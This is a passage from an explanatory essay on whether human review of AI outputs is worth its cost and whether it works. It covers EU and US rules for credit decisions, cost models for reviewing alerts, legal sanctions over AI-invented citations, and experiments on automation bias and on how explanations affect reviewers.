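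Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the official text, covers high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start. Apart from its outright bans, the Act applies to operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly from then on. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.) If Marta's bank put its credit model into service in 2025 and never redesigned it, the bank might never have to comply with Articles 14, 26 or 86 for that model. The article doesn't settle whether retraining the model each year on new data would count as a significant change. Redesigning an old model to make it easier to explain might bring it under the Act.

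Since February 2025, the AI Act has required providers and deployers to take measures on "AI literacy", the understanding that their staff, including reviewers, need to work with AI. The duty also covers systems outside the high-risk class, so it includes fraud and money-laundering analysts. The Omnibus weakened it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Firms originally had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to support its development and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Forum also reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities meant to supervise certain AI systems.

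### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

Suppose Marta applies to an American bank instead. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. It generally gives the bank 30 days from receiving her completed application to notify her of the decision. If the bank refuses, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

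Regulation B requires a lender to give applicants its reasons for refusing credit, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. It doesn't require a person to review the application, and human review doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons.

The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. With invented numbers, Marta's comparison might look like this:

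| Factor | Marta's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 26 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, Marta's largest shortfall is 25 points, for payment history, and her next largest is 12. Compared with all applicants, her largest is 16 points, for time in her job, and her next largest is 12. Both comparisons are accurate, but they give different main reasons for the same refusal. A lender that used the second comparison and reported only the largest shortfall could comply and still leave Marta unaware that her late payments mattered. Feature attributions raise a similar problem, because they also measure each input's effect against a baseline that someone has to choose.

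American supervisors have asked banks to have people check their models, as well as to give customers reasons for decisions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. A validator could provide that by testing the credit model thoroughly without opening Marta's file. Supervisors can rewrite guidance more easily than a regulation, so the 2011 wording may not match what an examiner would ask for today.

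### Could a better explanation replace the reviewer?

For Marta's refusal, the EU and US rules compare as follows.

| Rule | In effect in December 2026? | Must a person look at her application? | What must the lender explain to her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15 | Yes | Only on request, if the lender automates under the contract or consent exception | How the system used her data to reach the result, if the decision was solely automated |
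| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, from 2 December 2027 | Not necessarily, but competent people must oversee the system | That the lender is using a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear | No | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Yes | No | The specific principal reasons |

Regulation B requires an American lender to give reasons for its decisions, but not to have a person review them. Under the GDPR, a better explanation wouldn't make automation necessary for a contract or create a law authorising it, but it could help make a customer's consent properly informed if the lender gave it before she agreed. Even then, Marta could insist on human intervention afterwards, and the UK rules also give her that right. Under Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, an explanation can't replace a person, because the decisions it lists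 need both, except for suspicious activity reports, which need only a person.

The AI Act is more flexible because it requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks. A lender could argue that a scorecard anyone can read needs fewer people overseeing it than a model nobody can trace by hand. That might justify reviewing a sample of refusals instead of all of them. The lender would still have to assign competent people with the authority to intervene.

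Better explanations could also give reviewers more to do. If the bank tells Marta only that she didn't meet its criteria, she may apply elsewhere. If it tells her that it rejected her because of two late payments, she can show it the letter in which her previous bank admits its mistake, and ask for a person to review the decision.

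## When is human review worth its cost to a firm?

Where the law lets a firm automate, the firm can decide whether to review an output by comparing the cost of the review with the losses it prevents. Suppose a bank has an AI system that recommends closing certain alerts, and an analyst can check each recommendation before the alert closes. The bank needs six numbers to make this comparison.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
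| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Share of recommendations that are wrong | 2% |
| d | Catch rate | 60% |
| L | Average loss when a wrong recommendation goes through | €20,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | €30 |
| f | Share of right recommendations that the analyst overturns | 3% |
| K | Loss from overturning a right recommendation | €500 |

A review prevents a loss only if the recommendation is wrong and the analyst notices. That happens with probability p·d, so the average saving is p·d·L. The bank pays c whatever the analyst finds. The review also does harm if the recommendation was right and the analyst overturns it, which has probability (1 − p)·f and costs K, for example in hours spent investigating an innocent customer. A review is therefore worth its cost if

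p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

With the values in the table, the left side is €240 and the right side is €44.70, so each review is worth about €195 to the bank. That value shrinks as the AI system improves, and reaches zero when p is about 0.37%, or one wrong recommendation in 267. Below that rate, the bank would do better to accept the recommendations without review.

L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it averages over all uncaught errors, including those nobody discovers. Wrongly closing an alert might cost the bank nothing 999 times in 1,000 and €20 million the other time, which also averages €20,000. Such a bank could go for years without a visible loss and wrongly conclude that its reviewers were a waste of money.

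### Cheaper reviews can be worth less

Suppose the AI system starts explaining its recommendations, which halves the cost of a review to €15. If analysts still catch 60% of the errors, the value of a review rises to about €210. If they catch only 30%, it drops to about €90, because the bank saves €15 on the analyst's time but loses €120 through errors the analyst would previously have caught.

A much smaller fall in the catch rate would cancel the saving. At these values, each percentage point of catch rate is worth €4 per review, so a drop from 60% to about 56% offsets the €15 saving. Few firms could detect such a small change without testing their reviewers on many known errors.

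A bank with a backlog, such as OCBC, whose analysts see only a tiny share of the cases scored, should calculate this differently because it could use the time it saves to review more cases. Before labour costs, one of the original reviews is worth about €225. Two of the quicker ones take the same time and, at a catch rate of 40%, are worth about €291 together, assuming the second case is as likely to contain an error as the first. The bank would lose out only if the catch rate fell below about 32%. The same explanation could therefore benefit a bank with a long queue and harm one that already reviews every case.

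Explanations can also change f by persuading reviewers to accept correct outputs. In the earlier example of 100 alerts, explanations led the reviewer to accept eight more correct outputs and three more wrong ones. At €500 for each correct output overturned and €20,000 for each error let through, the bank would gain €4,000 and lose €60,000. In this example, explanations would be worth using only if an uncaught error cost less than about 2.7 times as much as a wrongly overturned output, or if the explanations saved a lot of time.

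### What uncaught errors have cost

Public cases give some idea of L. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report by Deloitte on the department's system for automating welfare penalties. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, and Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, more than a fifth of its fee of about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. It did so even though the department said that the substance of the report still stood.

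Suppose that checking every source would have taken 40 hours and cost A$200 an hour, or A$8,000 in total. Even if the refund were the only loss, the check would have been worth doing if it had more than about an 8% chance of preventing that loss. Deloitte (2025) wrote in its apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The firm evidently had a review process, but it didn't help here because people didn't follow it.

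Penalties for lawyers who cite invented cases have ranged from a small fine to the loss of their client's case. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. When the court challenged him, he filed two more documents that cited invented cases. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

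Checking all 60 citations would have cost $5,750, if we also assume ten minutes per citation and use the $575 hourly rate the court accepted for the opposing lawyer. Almost one in four citations was invented, so even a modest fine would have justified the check. But the judge imposed the severe sanction mainly because the lawyer kept submitting invented citations after warnings, so it isn't a good estimate of what a first mistake costs.

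Court penalties for AI errors in legal filings vary widely. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one lawyer was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. After a clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports $109,700 in combined sanctions and costs for one lawyer in Oregon. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000 in opposing counsel's fees. The court also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find that lawyer incompetent to practise, and losing a licence would cost most lawyers far more than $55,000.

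The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company blog. The database can't show how often AI-drafted citations are wrong, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with AI. Averaging its fines would overstate L, since an invented citation that nobody notices usually costs the lawyer nothing.

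Courts can raise L without raising fines, though, by making errors more likely to be found. The judge in Flycatcher made the offending lawyer pay for the hours his opponent had spent finding the fake citations, and called the investigation a service to the court. National Law Review suggests that this may give lawyers a financial reason to check each other's filings. Nobody has a similar incentive to look for wrongly closed money-laundering alerts, so a bank may feel less pressure to review them, even if those errors do more harm.

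### What checking costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight often makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running an AI customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20 to 25%. On those figures, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by only about a tenth. A bank therefore has good reason to be interested in ways to make reviews quicker.

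McKinsey sells advice on AI and doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate. The percentages also leave out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Tokens can be a much larger expense for tasks that need a lot of computing, such as writing code.

McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of an AI agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. It estimates that the complete process could cost about $10 to $30 per customer, down from $50 to $150. If each review cost $30, reviewing 10 to 20% of runs would add $3 to $6 per customer. Reviewing every run would add $30, which is at least as much as the estimated cost of the whole process.

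Reviewing only some recommendations can be better than reviewing all of them, even for a firm that could afford to check everything. The invented bank's average error rate is 2%, but suppose that 10% of its recommendations are wrong 18% of the time and the other 90% only about 0.2% of the time. Each review of the risky tenth then gains the bank about €2,118, while each review of the rest loses it about €18, even though reviewing everything still looks worthwhile on average. The risky tenth is hard to identify, however. Sharma's rule for sending cases to a person missed most of the wrong verdicts.

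Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will spread through the economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) As AI makes work cheaper to produce, they expect people's capacity to check it to become the main limit on its value. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ the verifier's experience

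and a firm checks the work only if this is below a budget that depends on what the task is worth. The invented bank's budget would be about €225 per review, the most it could pay an analyst before reviews stopped being worthwhile.

The lawyers and the bank differ in the middle term, the wait to learn whether an output was right. A lawyer can find out within minutes whether a cited case exists, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a customer was laundering money, if it ever does. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole wait, even though the analyst works on other cases in the meantime, because they count the time during which the verifier remains liable for an undetected error. Experience makes checking quicker but also raises the verifier's wage, so an expert's reviews can cost more even though they take less time.

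A firm also counts only its own losses. If the bank's error rate dropped to 0.2%, each review would cost it about €21 more than it saved, so the bank would stop reviewing. But if each wrongly closed alert also cost fraud victims €80,000, each review would save the bank and the victims together about €75 more than it cost. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will deploy unchecked AI because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for more of the harm, which would raise L in the review condition.

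They also warn that AI could reduce the supply of good reviewers. If AI handles all the simple alerts, junior analysts get fewer cases to learn from, and in ten years the bank may have fewer people who can recognise a difficult one. A bank that sets d at 60% because its current staff catch 60% of errors would not account for this possible decline.

Using a second AI system as the reviewer would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues argue that the two systems may share the same blind spots. The lawyer in Flycatcher put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and it still contained 14 invented cases. One careless lawyer's experience can't show how often AI reviewers fail, and the paper by Catalini and colleagues is a theoretical model with no data from firms. The paper also recommends tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into signals experts can process reliably. An explanation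 could be such a tool if it makes checking cheaper without reducing the share of errors caught.

### Why reviewers may stop trying

The review condition treats the catch rate as fixed, but it depends on how hard the reviewer tries. At 20 minutes per alert, an analyst reviews 24 alerts in an eight-hour day. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the analyst sees an error about every two days. At the break-even rate of 0.37%, the analyst sees one about every 11 days but still has to read every file carefully.

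*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this loss of motivation. A firm must choose among several projects, and both a person and an AI system try to find out which is best. The AI succeeds with probability E and the person with probability e, which the person can raise by putting in more effort. The AI looks for the project the firm prefers, but the person may prefer a different one.

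A better AI gives the reviewer less reason to work, whoever has the final say. If the AI decides, the reviewer's work matters only when the AI finds no answer. If the reviewer decides, their own answer is used whenever they find one. Otherwise they can fall back on the AI's suggestion, and the better that suggestion is, the less they lose by putting in less effort.

In a simple version of the model, effort costs the person e²/2 and finding their preferred project is worth 1 to them. The person then chooses e = 1 − E if the AI decides, and e = 1 − βE if the person decides, where β is how much the firm's preferred project is worth to the person. With β = 0.5, this gives:

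| AI's chance of success (E) | Person's effort if the AI decides | Person's effort if the person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A mediocre AI can leave the firm worse off than no AI. Suppose the person and the firm want the same project, and a person working alone always finds it. The firm then gives the final say to an AI that succeeds half the time. The person halves their effort, so when the AI fails, the person finds the project only half the time. The firm now gets the right project 75% of the time, down from 100%. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people putting in effort.

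An analyst's job differs from this model because the analyst usually sees the AI's recommendation before deciding how closely to examine the file. The result also depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which the paper doesn't measure. But the result suggests an economic reason for the European data-protection authorities' insistence that a reviewer must be able to change the decision, since people have more reason to examine a file if their conclusion will count.

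Something similar could happen at the invented bank. With 2% of recommendations wrong, 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors, and the analysts catch 12 and miss 8. If a better AI system halves the errors to 10, but the analysts relax so much that they catch only one, nine errors get through, one more than before. The catch rate would have to fall below 20% for more errors to get through than before, and only measured catch rates can show whether reviewers become that careless.

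A bank would struggle to explain to its supervisor why it deliberately chose a worse model. It could instead place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases, so that analysts see errors more often and the bank can tell who catches them. It could also reward analysts for the errors they catch. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

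### What a signature is worth

A firm may also pay for reviews that catch very little, because it wants a record that somebody approved the output. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

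Banks use AI to update credit scores and property values, but still have people decide how much money to set aside for bad loans, according to accounting advisers quoted in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026). One adviser said the obstacle to using AI for that decision is that regulators and auditors need to know how the bank arrived at the figure, and some AI tools can't show them. If that is the main reason for human sign-off, a model that could explain its figure faithfully might weaken the case for sign-off. But the advisers also value bankers' judgement, which an explanation doesn't provide.

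The review condition can include this legal protection. Let s be the share of the loss that the firm avoids because it can show that a person reviewed the output, even though the person missed the error. The average saving from a review then rises from p·d·L to

p·L·[d + (1 − d)·s]

An analyst who approves every output unread costs the bank €2 per case and never catches an error or overturns a correct output. If the signature alone removes half of the loss (s = 50%), unread approval is worth €198 to the bank, compared with about €275 for careful review. Unread approval is worth more than careful review only if s is above about 82%.

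Courts have given lawyers far less protection. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* (2026) covers a New York case, LiveVideo, in which a lawyer let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The papers carried his typed signature, and the court sanctioned him for abandoning a duty he could not delegate. His signature made things worse, so s would be negative. The judge in Flycatcher likewise held that submitting cases without reading them would break the rules even if the lawyer's explanation were entirely true.

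These lawyers had a personal duty to read what they filed, so a bank's supervisor might treat an analyst's approval differently. But a bank that relied on analysts approving files they hadn't read would run the risk of someone asking an analyst what was in the file.

### Who takes the blame

Human review can protect a firm legally while exposing the reviewer to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who oversee automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed or managed it.

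One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, but it was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one critical tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. The operators did make the accident worse, but early news coverage focused much more on their mistakes than on the plant's design and management.

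An analyst with two minutes per alert, no access to the customer's file and a score nobody can explain is in a similar position. The lawyers in the citation cases were not, because they could have looked up the cases. Blame also does not always fall on the last person to handle the work. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over invented citations but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

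If analysts do expect blame, they may protect themselves at the firm's expense. Missing a money launderer could end an analyst's career, while needlessly investigating an innocent customer might go unnoticed. Suppose this leads the invented bank's analysts to overturn 20% of correct recommendations to close an alert, up from 3%. The value of a review would fall from €195 to about €112, and the analysts' catch rate would have to rise from 60% to about 81% to make up the loss.

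An explanation could protect the analyst by showing that the decision was reasonable given the available evidence. It could also make the analyst easier to blame. If the screen listed a rapid series of transfers among the reasons for concern and the analyst closed the alert anyway, the bank can point to the warning, even if the analyst had only two minutes to read it.

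## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The invented bank's analysts were assumed to catch 60% of wrong recommendations. Researchers have mostly studied tasks with checkable answers, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, because the right answer in a money-laundering case may never be known. People in these experiments usually did better with an AI system than alone, but often worse than the system alone.

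### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as closing an alert on the system's advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem that the system didn't flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes earlier research on airline pilots who relied on cockpit signals instead of looking for information themselves. It also cites findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer to other people reduces automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

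Reviewers may also stop looking closely because errors are rare. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about this. Boredom is one explanation, but an alert analyst might make the same choice. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a reviewer who can either follow the AI or spend effort C to find the right answer, with C measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The reviewer makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong is at least C. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an analyst has no reason to make a check that takes effort worth more to them than 2% of the value of a correct decision. A long queue raises C because other alerts are waiting.

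In this model, reviewers who underestimate the AI make better decisions because they check more often. This result depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that a check always gives the right answer.

Green cites evidence that automating part of a job can erode people's skills and make the rest of the job harder. The shortage of good reviewers that Catalini and colleagues warn about could therefore affect experienced staff as well as new ones.

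People can also rely too little on automated systems. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the system is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle establish the answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts. Compliance work includes both kinds of task. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, but a loan officer can only estimate whether a borrower will repay. A bank might therefore rely too much on AI in one department and too little in another.

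### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided whether to interview each applicant, based only on mathematical ability. The first 12 were practice, with feedback, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on the other 32. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done in maths. He randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or a system that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. Software engineers had built the 75% and 85% systems for an experiment published in 2020.

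The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI, so the figures are approximate.

| AI system | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate system, which supports the idea that people try less when the AI is better. The evidence that trying less led to worse decisions is weaker, because the one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker system had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, and that evidence was borderline.

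In Dell'Acqua's estimates, recruiters with the 85% system did about two points better than those without AI, though that difference could be chance too. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book by Ethan Mollick, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's estimates don't show that.

The recruiters lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Those with the nearly perfect system rejected about 15% of its recommendations, almost always wrongly. Those with the 85% accurate system would have made 11 more correct decisions per 100 if they had accepted every recommendation without reading it.

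Dell'Acqua doesn't report a catch rate, but the table allows a rough estimate. Of 100 recommendations from the 85% system, 15 are wrong, and the recruiters rejected 26. If k of those 26 were errors, the number of correct decisions was

85 − (26 − k) + k = 59 + 2k

They made 74 correct decisions, so they caught an estimated 7.5 errors, or about half. The same calculation gives a catch rate of 94% for the 75% system. That rate is hard to believe for people who misjudged 28% of applicants on their own, so the estimate of one half may also be far from correct.

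Experienced recruiters gained about 11 points from the nearly perfect system, while less experienced ones gained 17. With the 75% system, the experienced group gained about three points and the less experienced group almost nothing. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more willing to think for themselves, which helped only when the AI made enough mistakes.

### When a person makes the AI's decisions worse

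People seem to often overrule an AI that is better at the task, which is a problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The differences below are in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

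| Performance of person and AI together | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Compared with the AI, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Compared with the person, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe results in which human review made an AI's answers less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews they overturned four more right outputs than wrong ones. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs, a catch rate of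 at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Review can be a good investment even when it lowers accuracy. At the invented bank, 2 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. The analysts catch 1.2 of them on average and overturn about 2.9 right ones, so accuracy drops from 98% to about 96%. By Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, the bank would be better off without its analysts. But a missed error costs the bank 40 times as much as a wrongly overturned recommendation, so review still saves it money.

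Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to performance on average. Explanations could still affect the catch rate, which overall accuracy can hide, as in the earlier example of 100 alerts.

Results varied widely between experiments, whose participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), but the difference could be due to chance. A lawyer editing an AI draft may therefore face different problems from an analyst accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

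### Bankers who knew that the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to compliance work (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose which applicant to lend to in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to repay. Each banker earned what one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The human-resources staff made similar choices, but their earnings depended on how many sums the person they hired had solved in five minutes.

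A third of the professionals chose without AI. The rest received recommendations from models built from many decision trees. One version ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, while the fair system removed that preference and the discriminatory one led participants to favour men. The discriminatory system also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair one did not remove nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

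With both systems, participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed which applicants participants favoured overall. A bank that sees its loan officers often override a model could therefore wrongly conclude that they are correcting its bias.

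In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. Everyone in the experiment who received a recommendation also saw how much each characteristic had contributed to it, so the experiment can't show how participants would have done with recommendations but no explanations.

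### Call workers who corrected a faulty score

Reviewers at work have sometimes done much better. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff risk scores from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault caused errors in some of the inputs, which were often recorded as zero, so some cases received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions up to December 2017.

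Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited. The call workers evidently recognised risks that the displayed scores had understated.

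Staff were less successful at catching errors when the software's score was too high. The highest-risk cases went to investigation unless a supervisor agreed to drop them. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the software flagged as highest-risk, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the original records, which still contained the correct information. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, and someone hired later might have relied on it more. The tool showed only the score, without reasons. The researchers suggest that showing the score's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

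This was an unusually favourable test of human review. Staff had access to the right information when the software's was wrong, whereas the recruiters had to find errors in predictions about applicants they knew little about. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. Although staff corrected individual cases, they apparently didn't realise that the software was miscalculating its inputs.

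### How much this says about compliance staff

The participants in these three studies were not money-laundering analysts, auditors or lawyers. The closest were the 705 bankers in the Commission's experiment, but they chose between borrowers in a game and had no customer file to search. The AI systems were also unlike much of what firms now use. They produced scores or recommendations from structured data, while a language model can write a persuasive argument for closing an alert.

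An analyst who can open the transactions and the customer's file has the same advantage as the Allegheny call workers, but one with two minutes and a summary is closer to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who spent 20 or 30 seconds on each application. The recruiters' job was easier in some ways. At least 15% of the imperfect systems' recommendations were wrong, so there was usually an error to find within a few minutes, and the recruiters had practised with feedback. If a bank's AI were wrong 2% of the time, its analysts would see far fewer errors and might never learn which ones they had missed.

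Mistakes also have much more serious consequences for the analyst, which could lead to more careful reading or more unnecessary investigations. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. That claim is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece, and a bank would still have to find out whether its own analysts can do this.

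The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, another opinion piece, calls for testing human oversight because it works in some settings and fails in others. The researchers who wrote it report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations. A bank could test its own staff by planting errors in the AI outputs they review.

### Could requiring review make things worse?

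Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies promise, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges deciding sentences consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to correct for them. Green says that judges often override such scores in punitive and racially biased ways. He thinks agencies should improve or stop using algorithms that need frequent correction.

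He also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it, much as Elish describes. He would replace those rules with requirements for the agency, not with full automation. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before it started.

The evidence supports Green's view that nobody should assume review works, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't catch AI errors. He relies partly on findings that people's overrides are usually wrong, which can be true even of good reviewers when errors are rare. At the invented bank, about 71% of overrides are mistakes because the AI's right recommendations far outnumber its wrong ones. Green also acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception.

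Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (2025), an article about the EU's AI Act, identifies accountability as one of them, because oversight rules assign responsibility to particular people. Review also gives customers someone who can hear their objections. When Marta brings her previous bank's letter about the mishandled direct debit, she shows the loan officer where the mistake is and supplies evidence the model never had, so the officer doesn't have to search hundreds of files for a rare error.

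Green objects that this puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know they can ask for a review or can't manage the effort. Even a successful challenge may help only the person who makes it. The loan officer can reverse Marta's refusal, but someone with authority over the model would have to find out how many other customers the bank refused because of the same mishandled payments.

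## Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs in controlled experiments?

In most of the experiments below, explanations didn't help people reject wrong outputs, and in some, people who saw explanations followed wrong outputs more closely. An explanation might still show a reviewer where the model went wrong, as Marta's letter showed the loan officer, but before any customer complains. The clearest success came from large mazes, where following the AI's route took far less work than solving the maze, and a wrong route visibly ran through a wall.

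Researchers usually give some people the AI's output alone and others the same output with an explanation, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong outputs. Most participants have been members of the public recruited online.

### Early experiments

If an AI system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they have understood nothing. Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations in that study made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, even when the explanations came from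 people.

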